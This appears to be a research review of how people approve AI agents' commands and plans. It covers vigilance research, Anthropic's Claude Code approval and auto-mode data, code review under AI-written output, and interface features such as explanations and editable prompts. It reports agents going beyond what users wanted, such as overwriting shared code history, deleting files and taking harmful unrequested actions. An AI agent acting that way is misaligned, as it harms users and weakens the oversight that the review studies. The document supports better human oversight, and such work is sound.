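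The evidence that low workload is harmful is weaker than one might expect. In both experiments that compared active control with monitoring, the clearest loss came when people monitored heavy traffic. Endsley and Rodgers (1997), in *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload*, cite studies of controllers' errors on the job, which found more of them under low and moderate workload than under high workload. But controllers may simply spend more time at those levels, and the investigators who estimated workload had little training in doing so.

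Endsley and Rodgers also describe an analysis of incidents that controllers and pilots had reported voluntarily. The controllers' most common problem in perceiving a situation was failing to monitor or observe information. The analysts attributed 53% of those failures to distraction, 18% to high workload and only 12% to problems of vigilance. Voluntary reports are not a representative sample, but these suggest that people also miss information for more ordinary reasons than long, uneventful monitoring.

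None of the four experiments varied how often errors occurred, which is probably the condition that matters most for someone approving a good machine's output. In 1993, US en route centers recorded only 430 cases in which a controller let aircraft get too close, about one for every 86,000 aircraft handled. Researchers running a simulator trial for a few days have to include failures much more often than that to learn anything.

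Signal detection theory shows why rarity can lower the catch rate even in a reviewer who is neither tired nor bored. Gawron (2019), in *The Watching*, gives the formula for the best threshold, β. For a reviewer, β is how many times more likely the evidence must be under a wrong proposal than under a sound one before rejecting it pays off. If *p* is the share of proposals that are wrong, then:

β = [(1 − *p*) ÷ *p*] × [(value of accepting a sound proposal + cost of a false rejection) ÷ (value of catching a wrong one + cost of missing it)]

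With the points Strickland used, the second bracket is (1 + 1) ÷ (1 + 9), or 0.2. β is therefore 1.8 when one proposal in ten is wrong and about 200 when one in 1,000 is. In the standard version of the theory, a reviewer as good as Strickland's participants at telling wrong advice from sound would catch about 79% of the errors at a threshold of 1.8, but only about 9% at a threshold of 200. The share of sound proposals wrongly rejected would fall from about 9% to almost none.

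This reviewer is doing what the points reward. To bring the catch rate back to 79% when errors are a hundred times rarer, the penalty for missing one would have to rise from 9 points to about 1,100. The direction of this effect is important, but the percentages are only illustrative, because real people don't weigh evidence this exactly and the theory assumes that the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width. If missing a rare error would be very harmful, the reviewer needs to know that and be judged accordingly, because they will keep learning from daily experience that objections are usually mistaken.

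Gawron describes a "vicious circle" that could make the problem worse. An observer who seldom reports a signal comes to believe that signals are rarer than they are, so they demand stronger evidence and report even fewer. A reviewer who never learns about the errors they approved could likewise come to underestimate how common errors are and flag fewer of them. Rest breaks may help a tired reviewer but would not correct this belief, which is one argument for planting test items.

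### How approving differs from watching a screen

Much of this research concerns people who have to notice for themselves when something needs attention, such as radar operators watching for faint signals. A reviewer instead receives an advisory or permission prompt that needs an answer, and so cannot overlook it in the way that an operator can overlook a faint signal. The risk is that the reviewer will answer the prompt without understanding it.

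*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* distinguishes *executive vigilance*, which means judging each event to decide whether it is the rare one that needs a different response, from *arousal vigilance*, which means staying ready to give the same quick response whenever a signal appears. Approving plans is supposed to require executive vigilance. A reviewer who has learned to click "yes" whenever a prompt appears has turned it into an arousal vigilance task, and could remain fast and reliable at clicking without checking the plans.

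Real review is also more complicated than most laboratory tasks. Touchstone, who studied monitoring for the FAA, points out that operators usually have to interpret what they detect, decide what to do, carry it out and judge the consequences. This extra thinking may keep a reviewer involved, as it seems to have done for Strickland's participants, who kept judging the aircraft for themselves. But it also takes effort, and according to the depletion account, that effort would eventually reduce the reviewer's attention.

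Reviewers also often have more control over their time than people in vigilance experiments. The psychologist Peter Hancock has argued that the vigilance decrement is largely a product of experiments that force people to keep watching. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because studies of automated driving and military surveillance have found similar declines in more realistic settings. Still, people do better when they can set their own pace. A developer can usually leave a prompt unanswered and come back to it, whereas the controllers in MUFASA had 15 seconds to respond.

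Approval is more limited than monitoring in one respect, because someone who only answers prompts has no chance to notice a conflict that the software missed.

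## How people approve the actions and plans of AI agents

Before making automatic review the default for many customers, Anthropic tested how often people approve a dangerous command. It published the results in August 2026 in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

### One dangerous command

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work in an environment built for the study rather than on their own code. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but they thought the study was about coding, not approvals. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

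Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Allowing for chance, the true refusal rate among similar testers is probably between 12% and 16%. The classifier that reviews actions in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate didn't change with session length. The testers' drop looks like a vigilance decrement, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures describe different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through them faster from the start. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group or whether it randomized when the command appeared.

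It also doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands. Claude Code users refuse 3% of permission prompts, which gives a rough baseline. If the testers refused harmless commands at that rate, they were more than five times as likely to refuse the dangerous command as a harmless one early in a session, but less than twice as likely after 50 prompts. That would mean some testers were reading the prompts at first and very few still were later.

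### What human review would have added

Anthropic also compared the testers' and the classifier's decisions on each command. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers refused six that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

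Human review and the classifier together would have stopped 943 dangerous commands (89.6%), six more than the classifier alone (89.0%). That is one extra command for every 175 or so dangerous ones. If one prompt in 200 were dangerous, as in the earlier example with two reviewers, people would have had to answer about 200,000 prompts to catch those six commands.

The testers did especially badly on the commands that the classifier missed, presumably because some commands looked harmless to both. They refused six of those 116 commands (5%), compared with 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116, and the probability of refusing six or fewer would have been well under 1%.

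This overlap matters less than the testers' low catch rate. Even 16 extra catches would have raised the combined total only to about 90.5%. A reviewer who caught 90% of dangerous commands, independently of the classifier, would have stopped about 104 of the 116 and raised the total to almost 99%. A careful reviewer could therefore add much more protection than these testers did.

A developer working on their own project may also be better placed to catch what the classifier misses. In its March account, Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The classifier missed about nine of them (17%). In most of the misses that staff examined, it identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this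 as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code.

Developers know what they meant by such a request. The testers were working in an unfamiliar environment and probably knew less about what was meant, so the six extra catches could understate what a real user would add. Some of the 52 actions were in the March collection because an employee had refused them, so people catch some of these mistakes in their own work. Anthropic hasn't said how many of the nine misses an employee had caught.

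### Would developers do better in their own projects?

Nothing important could break in the test, which may have made the testers more willing to approve actions. In a survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 82% of software practitioners said they were more likely to grant a permission when the agent was working in a controlled or isolated environment. On the other hand, people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, which would have pushed the catch rate up.

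Anthropic sells the product and had an interest in showing that the new default was safe. Its article gives no examples of the planted commands and doesn't say who chose them. The more closely they resembled the dangers listed in the classifier's instructions, the better the classifier would have done. These doubts affect the 89% more than the 13.6%, because it's hard to see how a biased choice of "clearly dangerous" commands could have made people approve so many of them.

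People caught far more in an independently funded experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The participants worked outside the software industry and supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. In one group, 34 people each approved or denied 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. They blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task and allowed 94.1% of those it required, spending about eight seconds on each action.

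This review was easier for participants than reviewing a sixtieth shell command of the day is for developers, who have none of the same advantages. The prompts described each action in plain language, there were only 18 of them, and more than a third described actions that should be blocked. Participants had also just answered questions about whether they would want an assistant to do such things.

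The actions that Yan counted as overreach weren't always unwelcome. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. The task hadn't asked for this, but many travelers would appreciate it. Only seven let it announce publicly that they were traveling. Someone who agreed to buy a $25 lounge pass may have been careless or may have wanted the pass.

In a second group, a model let routine actions through and sent ten of the 18 actions to the participant, including all seven that went too far. The 44 people in this group approved those seven actions 46% of the time. Whether that counts as a failure depends on how many participants wanted what they approved.

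### What developers say they check

Developers describe themselves as more careful than the testers were. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default (people could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges.

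A developer who skims harmless requests but stops at every deletion would approve most requests and still catch many of the dangerous ones. The Anthropic testers didn't manage this, although their planted command was clearly dangerous. The FAA's work with controllers showed that people who miss information often don't know they have missed it, so the survey answers are weak evidence of what developers would catch.

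Developers who carefully review their agents' code don't seem to be more careful than other developers when approving the agents' actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. The actions ranged from using the internet, which 36% often approved this way, to reading passwords and other sensitive files, which 21% did.

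Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were also less careful. Among them, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not heard of one. The gap remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both their awareness of incidents and how carefully they approved actions. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported less careful approval than others for six of the seven types of action.

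Developers who inspected *diffs*, which show the old and new versions of code side by side or line by line, were less likely to approve four of the more sensitive types of action without careful review. They may just be more careful people, or they may be used to having something concrete to check, which a single-line command often doesn't provide.

An approval prompt can be too short to review properly, even for someone who reads it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt gave them too little information (a few reports fall into both groups). For example, a request to run a Python setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. The study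 covers only cases that ended in damage, so it can't show how often prompts prevented it.

### What users approve and what they stop being asked

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, up from 93% in the March account. Users may have become less attentive, but the agent may also have improved, and the number of users has grown quickly. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many people approve by reflex, but acknowledges that most of the commands are probably safe. As the example of the two reviewers showed, an approval rate alone doesn't show whether people approve by reflex or because the commands are safe.

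The 97% also leaves out everything that users have told the agent to stop asking about. As of June 2026, Anthropic reports:

- 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.
- 62% had either switched off all permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.
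- 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

Many of the rules are very broad. About 5% of users have a rule that allows any shell command, and another 43% have one that allows any program in a language such as Python, which gives the agent almost the same freedom because it can write a Python program to do nearly anything. (It isn't clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with rules.) A developer with such a rule may still see prompts and think of themselves as approving the agent's work, while the commands that could do the most damage run without a prompt.

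The approval rate rose even though standing permissions should have lowered it. People tend to set these permissions for things they always approve, so the requests that still appear as prompts are the more doubtful ones. The rise makes it a bit more plausible that people were paying less attention over time, though a better agent would also raise the rate.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use by having a model grade Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026. The analysis covered only accounts that had opted in. The model scored the severity of any harm from 0 to 10, where 0 was a fully reversible change on the user's own machine, 7 was damage such as deleting rows from a live production database, and 10 was irreversible harm to a whole company. It also scored how explicitly the user had asked for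 the action.

Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of severity 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level tested.

These are percentages of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and the article doesn't give the rate at which each kind was flagged. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automatic ones. Out of 100,000 sessions of each kind, 63 manual sessions and 72 automatic ones would have contained serious harm, and manual approval would look slightly safer. Serious harm would be more common in automatic sessions whenever they were flagged more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. This is plausible because an agent that works longer without stopping has more chances to do something that looks suspicious.

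People also choose the mode to suit the work. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, interviewed Anthropic customers who normally use auto mode. An engineer at the software company Gusto checks each action by hand when working on live infrastructure. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro does the same when the agent reviews colleagues' code. If many users behave this way, manual sessions will include more of the work in which a mistake can reach a production database. They could then show more serious harm than auto mode sessions even if manual review were better. A handful of customers chosen by Anthropic can't show how common the habit is, but the company recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

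It's also unclear how much of the harm a person approved. In a manual session, a broad standing rule can let a command run without a prompt, whereas auto mode sets such rules aside and sends the command to the classifier. Some of the 6.3% may therefore come from commands that no one reviewed, rather than from poor review. The comparison is still useful evidence that manual approval, as people use it in practice, lets serious harm through, but it is much weaker evidence that switching a given developer to auto mode would cut that harm by more than half.

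### Approving a plan before the work begins

Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, 13 times the rate at which they reject permission prompts. People approving plans by reflex wouldn't reject so many, so users are evidently reading at least some of them.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares how agents ask for approval and finds that plans and previews of file changes contain the most information, while most prompts in everyday use show a raw command on a single line. A user who rejects a plan loses little, because the agent hasn't done anything yet. In Claude Code, the alternative to approving a plan is to keep planning, so many rejections are probably requests for a revision. Users who choose plan mode presumably want to discuss the plan.

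Much of the 39% may therefore reflect personal preference. Controllers in the MUFASA trial rejected a quarter of their own earlier solutions without finding anything dangerous in them. Testing whether people notice faulty plans requires knowing which plans are faulty.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment with 248 people recruited online. An agent built on GPT-3.5, an early language model, drew up step-by-step plans for six everyday tasks and carried them out in a simulation. Three of the six plans were faulty. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result. Depending on their group, they could edit the plans, correct the agent while it worked, do both or do neither.

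The table shows the 63 participants who could do neither.

| Task | Plan | Participants who distrusted the plan | Runs that ended correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | Faulty | 11% | 0% |
| Credit card repayment | Faulty | 21% | 78% |
| Television repair booking | Faulty | 10% | 44% |
| Alarm settings | Sound | 6% | 95% |
| Return flights | Sound | 13% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | Sound | 19% | 6% |

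Another 64 participants also had to accept the plans unchanged but could intervene later. Across both groups, average distrust was about 13% for faulty and sound plans alike, so people's doubts were unrelated to which plans were wrong. He and colleagues think the faulty plans were convincing because they were clearly structured and covered most of what the task required. One participant reported mostly leaving the plans alone because "they looked fine".

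The currency task is the clearest failure. The tutorial had explained that the agent could perform only one action for each main step, but the plan put both exchanges into a single step, so one of the two transactions was lost every time. Trusting the credit card plan was more reasonable because it usually worked, although the researchers rated it as imperfect. The average therefore makes participants look somewhat worse than they were.

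The trip to Japan shows the opposite problem. The plan was sound, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Across the experiment, about a third of the tasks with a top-rated plan still ended with the wrong result. Someone who approves a good plan but doesn't check how the agent carries it out has no protection against this kind of error.

Letting people edit the plans did not help overall. In the currency task, editing raised the share of correct results from zero to between 10% and 13%, but participants also damaged plans that had been fine. In the alarm task, the share fell from between 89% and 95% without editing to between 75% and 82% with it. Involving people during the work was a little more useful. It raised the share of correct results for the trip to Japan from 6% to 23%, but no other task clearly improved.

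These participants weren't working on their own projects, and they answered a question about trust instead of deciding whether to approve a real plan. A developer reading a plan for a familiar program should do better. Newer agents also make fewer crude mistakes than GPT-3.5 did, but their remaining mistakes may be harder to see.

### From approving to interrupting

With practice, many users stop approving individual actions and watch the agent instead. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes this change in Claude Code before auto mode existed. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%.

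Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. A *turn* runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. People with about ten sessions' experience interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but have moved from checking each step to intervening when something goes wrong. The Decoder, however, wrote in a subheading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

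A turn without approvals can contain many more actions than one in which the agent keeps stopping for permission. If experienced users run longer turns, they could interrupt more turns and still stop a smaller share of the agent's actions. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Because the agent had improved, fewer interventions may have been appropriate.

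Users seem to interrupt agents mostly for reasons other than danger. In Anthropic's analysis, users stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of interruptions, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Others had got enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they step in, the most common reason, chosen by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, while 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

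Interrupting an agent is still oversight, though prompts about single actions support it poorly. But it depends on a person noticing a problem without being asked. The air traffic controllers who monitored dense traffic noticed conflicts almost two minutes later than those who controlled it, and an agent can run many commands in that time.

Whether a late interruption matters depends on what the agent has already done. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public programming interface are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. So for most work, stopping the agent a minute late means some cleanup. But that is still about 8,000 irreversible actions among the nearly one million in the sample, and stopping the agent afterward can't undo them.

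### Code review when output doubled

People also check an agent's work after it is finished. Developers usually submit a code change as a *pull request*, a proposal that colleagues can examine before it becomes part of the shared program. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, tracked this review at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026, using data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

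In June 2025 the company's technology chief told staff to double their output with AI within a year. By the researchers' measure, they did so in ten months, as monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. By the end, the company labeled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The total number of pull requests had tripled while the number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

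People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%. Nearly all of the decline was in reviews with a written comment, which fell from 39% of pull requests to 21%. Approvals without comment stayed at about 50%. Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that received an automatic AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

Reviewers kept doing careful work. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after, but approved about twice as many without comment afterward. One would expect this if reviewers have a fixed amount of time for proper checks and quickly approve everything else, although they may also approve silently after reading carefully and finding nothing wrong.

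The pattern extends beyond this company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organizations, many of them prominent AI developers. People reviewed a smaller share of pull requests made with AI than of those made without it, typically by about eight percentage points. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per line of code had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for pull requests made with AI and to 46% for the rest. Because comments declined for both kinds, some of the decline may come from overloaded reviewers or larger changes rather than from trust in AI.

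At the company that doubled its output, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers also weren't noticeably more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He, Agarwal and colleagues regard this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not against a slower one. Reversals don't capture service failures, code that is hard to maintain or faults that nobody has found, and a surge in new pull requests lowers the share of reversals even if their number stays the same.

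Reversals are also a flawed measure of review, because someone has to notice a fault before they can reverse it, and people who read less of the code will probably notice fewer faults. Even if quality did hold steady, the AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or the human comments may always have been mostly about style. The company changed the amount of code, the tools that wrote it and the way it was reviewed at the same time, so its records can't separate these explanations.

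## Interface features that affect how advice is checked

A reviewer's screen can make a wrong proposal easier or harder to catch. Designers can let people edit a proposal, ask for their own judgment before showing them advice, hold back some of the advice, explain it, or change what happens when nobody answers. Researchers have studied all of these features, but have mostly measured how often people accept advice or reach the right answer. Both measures can rise while people catch a smaller share of wrong proposals, because when most of the advice is correct, agreeing with it more often raises accuracy.

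### Editing a proposal

A reviewer who can only accept or reject a proposal has to either accept a bad detail or reject the whole proposal because of it. Editing lets them fix the detail and keep the rest. In 2008, NASA researchers tested this with airline pilots, who reviewed new routes that software had calculated to keep their aircraft away from others.

In *Pilot Confidence with ATC Automation using Cockpit Situation Display Tools*, by Ligda, Johnson and colleagues, 12 pilots each worked through 48 conflicts in traffic three times as dense as normal. In a third of the trials, the pilots could only carry out the software's route. In another third, they could also change it, such as by moving it sideways or adding a climb. In the rest, they had to design a route without a suggestion. They had up to 90 seconds in every trial.

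The pilots rated each route on a five-point scale, where the three lowest ratings meant they would at least probably contact a controller about it. They gave one of these low ratings to about 30% of the software's routes, about 20% of the routes they designed from scratch, and about 8% of the final routes when they had both a suggestion and the editing tool.

The pilots' comments on low-rated routes most often concerned efficiency (49% of those the researchers could classify), followed by safety (22%) and personal preference (20%). The software made no errors in this simulation, and every route kept the aircraft more than 5 nautical miles apart. The pilots therefore had no dangerous route to catch, and the study measured only their acceptance of the routes.

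Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since every pilot did the trials without editing before the trials with it. The researchers also excluded five other pilots who never mastered the display during training, so the tool might help an ordinary group of pilots less. Editing also takes time, and nine of the 12 pilots wanted more than 90 seconds for some conflicts. One said, "I just went with the first one that worked."

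People can also edit a sound proposal into a bad one, as participants did with some of the AI agent's plans in the *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment. The pilots avoided this, perhaps because they knew the task well. Software could reduce the risk for other users by checking each edit before carrying it out.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

People who see advice first may look only for reasons to agree with it. An interface that uses *cognitive forcing* makes them think before they can accept the advice, for example by asking for their own answer first. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in earlier experiments, this approach made people rely less on wrong advice but took more effort.

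In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter separation, in which nobody sees the AI's advice before deciding. One person and the AI judge the same case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, also without advice, makes the final decision.

Suppose each person is right with probability *h*, the AI is right with probability *a*, and their mistakes are unrelated. Then:

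accuracy = *ha* + *h*²(1 − *a*) + *ah*(1 − *h*)

When a second person settles disagreements between the first person and the AI, the final answer is right if the first person and the AI are both right, or if they disagree and the second person chooses correctly. If both people and the AI are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the final answer is right 89.6% of the time. The gain is smaller when people and the AI tend to make the same mistakes.

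Berger and colleagues simulated the method using 10 existing datasets, with more than 41,000 human judgments on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfake videos. In all 10, the method was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by about 4.5 percentage points on average. It required a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. At the average disagreement rate of about 33%, an organization would need about 133 human judgments for every 100 cases.

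The independent method was more accurate overall but worse at catching the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, the method was right about 12 percentage points less often than people with advice. People who had the correct answer but received wrong advice kept their answer 80% of the time, while the second person in the independent method rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time. The method was still more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. In those cases, people with advice switched from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one only 34% of the time, whereas the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time.

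Based on these averages, the independent method loses its advantage once accepting a wrong answer is more than about three times as harmful as rejecting a right one. Approving a dangerous command can easily exceed that ratio.

An organization that cares mainly about dangerous errors could treat every disagreement as a refusal instead of asking a second person. In these datasets, that would have stopped roughly 57% of the AI's wrong answers, but also about 27% of its right ones. Extending this approach to coding agents is an inference, since the datasets contain none. A developer could not predict every command an agent will run, but could specify beforehand which files or branches it may change, and software could then block any command that would change others.

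### Withholding some advice

Software can withhold proposals when its confidence is low, which should leave reviewers with fewer bad proposals and more attention for the rest. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested how people react to such a system.

In one study, 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. They answered first, then saw any advice from the AI and could change their answer. One group always received advice. The researchers told the other group that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, but it actually withheld advice on two decisions picked at random.

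The researchers measured acceptance on the last two decisions, when both groups received advice. Among the 115 participants who rated their own financial skills highest, those with the selective AI switched to its recommendation 53.3% of the time, compared with 38.2% for those who always got advice. Among everyone else, acceptance was 68.1% for those with the selective AI and 73.4% for those who always got advice, a difference that could be due to chance.

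Wolczynski and colleagues think that weighing up constant advice wears confident people down. Confident participants found the work less demanding with the selective AI. When their first answer was wrong, those who always got advice became less willing to take it as the session went on, while those with the selective AI did not. However, where the selective AI stayed silent, the other group's AI recommended a second good option, even to people who had already chosen a good one. The researchers found no sign that these needless disagreements made people less willing to take advice.

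All the advice in this experiment was correct, so it cannot show that withholding advice helps people detect errors. The experiment measured whether people accepted the advice, and an exploratory analysis found that confident people's final answers became more accurate. If the advice they still saw had included mistakes, people might have accepted more of those too.

If software withheld the proposals most likely to be wrong, errors would be rarer among the proposals people see. But reviewers tend to demand stronger evidence before objecting when errors are rare, so they could catch a smaller share of the errors that remain. People would also have to handle the hardest cases without help, as when an air traffic controller must resolve a conflict for which the software gave no advice.

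### Explaining the advice

An explanation is supposed to give the reviewer something to check. It can also work as an argument for accepting whatever the machine proposes.

Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable or too high. An AI model gave advice that was right for 75% of the cars. Some participants also saw a short written explanation, some saw separate verdicts based on the car's photographs and on its specifications, and some saw both.

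| What participants saw | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Right decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Advice and separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Advice and explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| Advice, separate verdicts and explanations | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

The group with the most information was the most accurate but had the lowest catch rate. Participants who followed every recommendation would have been right 75% of the time, so anything that made them agree more was likely to improve their accuracy.

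On average, explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. They did not help people reject wrong advice, and the share rejected went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change small enough to be chance. The separate verdicts measurably lowered the share of wrong advice that people rejected, from 41.9% to 35.8%.

Participants trusted the advice more when the two verdicts agreed, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was equally likely to be right either way. Agreement could be better evidence if the verdicts came from separate sources, but here the same model had produced both.

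*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) gave people the underlying evidence as well. Its 208 participants decided whether to use an AI system's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants used 36% of the wrong verdicts and 73% of the correct ones, and explanations made no significant difference to either rate. Choosing to do more research is easier than overruling the AI, which may partly explain why people resisted more of the wrong advice than in the car experiment.

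The documents the AI had based its verdict on were one click away in the same window, and all but three participants opened at least some of them. In earlier studies that linked to outside pages, people followed the links only 10% to 28% of the time. But written explanations reduced the share of participants who opened all the documents from 83% to between 55% and 57%. Because everyone had access to the documents, the experiment can't show how much that access improved the catch rate.

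Trials with air traffic controllers have focused on outcomes other than how well people check advice. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2026) had 11 experts and 10 student controllers use a display that showed only the software's solution and one that added a colored map of safe and dangerous paths. With the map, brain recordings indicated a lower mental workload, and participants were more willing to use the tool. In interviews, however, the experts preferred the plain display and warned that the map could hide important information. Because the researchers measured workload and acceptance, their results don't show whether the map would help anyone reject a bad solution.

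ENAC's *Final Validation Experiment of the TRUSTY Project* (2025) describes a March 2025 trial with 17 tower controllers. They managed Toulouse's main airport by radio while remotely supervising a small airfield, where AI flagged events from video and sound. According to CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, the system estimates the controller's workload and vigilance from signals such as brain activity. The developers want it to adjust its explanations accordingly. ENAC says the trial studied how people interact with AI in this setting, not how well the controllers performed. It was therefore not designed to test error detection.

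In a small qualitative study, *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), controllers thought aloud while they watched two AI agents manage simulated traffic. For each decision, the display marked the aircraft that the agent had taken into account. Controllers could see, for example, that one agent was guarding against an aircraft catching up with another at only 12 knots, which they considered irrelevant. The second agent also displayed complete plans for the traffic, and one controller said there was "a lot to interpret".

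These findings are preliminary and don't include counts of errors caught or missed. But the marked aircraft gave controllers a specific claim they could check against the radar picture in seconds. A paragraph arguing for a car's price is much harder to check. In the MAHALO trials, too, fuller explanations seem to have helped controllers mainly by showing them where they disagreed with the advice. Designers should probably favor explanations a reviewer can test over ones that merely sound convincing.

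### What happens when nobody answers

Experiments provide little evidence on whether it is safer for software to wait for consent or to act unless someone objects. People in MUFASA and the Delft experiment nearly always answered in time, so the default rarely took effect.

In a hypothetical case, a reviewer receives 1,000 proposals, 10 of them wrong. The reviewer leaves one in five unanswered for lack of time and catches 70% of the wrong proposals among the rest.

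- **If the software waits for consent**, about 2.4 wrong proposals go ahead, and 198 sound ones are left waiting.
- **If the software acts unless stopped**, about 4.4 wrong proposals go ahead, and no sound ones have to wait.

A single default for all proposals is hard to justify. Waiting is clearly better when a command could destroy a colleague's work, but it may be worse when two aircraft will lose separation in two minutes, since doing nothing is also dangerous.

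Defaults can also affect people who do answer. In the experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, the participant's own first answer stayed selected, so accepting the advice took an extra step. In the Delft experiment, the position of the accept button may have encouraged people to use it. Neither study varied the layout, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### A permission prompt, redesigned

The developer's request to clean up old branches can show how some of these features would fit together. Suppose the agent wants to delete three branches, and the prompt asks for permission to run this command:

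`git push origin --delete old-login search-test invoice-fix`

The developer has to know that "push origin" refers to the shared server. Nothing in the command shows whether anyone still uses the branches. A redesigned prompt could look like this:

> Delete 3 branches from the shared server? The copies on your computer will stay.
>
> **This may be permanent:** `invoice-fix` contains 4 changes that are in no other branch on the server.
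>
> **Server records:** Priya changed `invoice-fix` yesterday. Nobody has changed the other two since March.
>
> **Edit:** choose which branches to delete, or delete only the copies on your computer.
>
> Delete selected branches / Do not delete

A developer who meant only the local copies would see the mistake in the first line, and one who had forgotten about Priya would see it in the third. Most of the design is still based on inference.

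| Part of the prompt | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Effect in plain words | Inference |
| Warning about what may be permanent | Inference |
| Records from the server | Partly tested: people open evidence that is close at hand, but its effect on the catch rate is inference |
| Option to edit | Tested with pilots for acceptance; its effect on the catch rate is inference |
| No action without an answer | Inference |

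The software that displays the prompt should get the records directly from the server, because the agent could repeat the misunderstanding that produced the command if it summarized them. The Delft participants' diagram had a similar weakness because it relied on the same faulty data as the advice. Even server records can't show whether Priya still needs the branch.

The prompt leaves out the agent's reasons for the deletion. The developer could open them with a click after seeing the records. Showing the records first is also an inference from Warren and colleagues' finding that people open less of the evidence when they already have an explanation.

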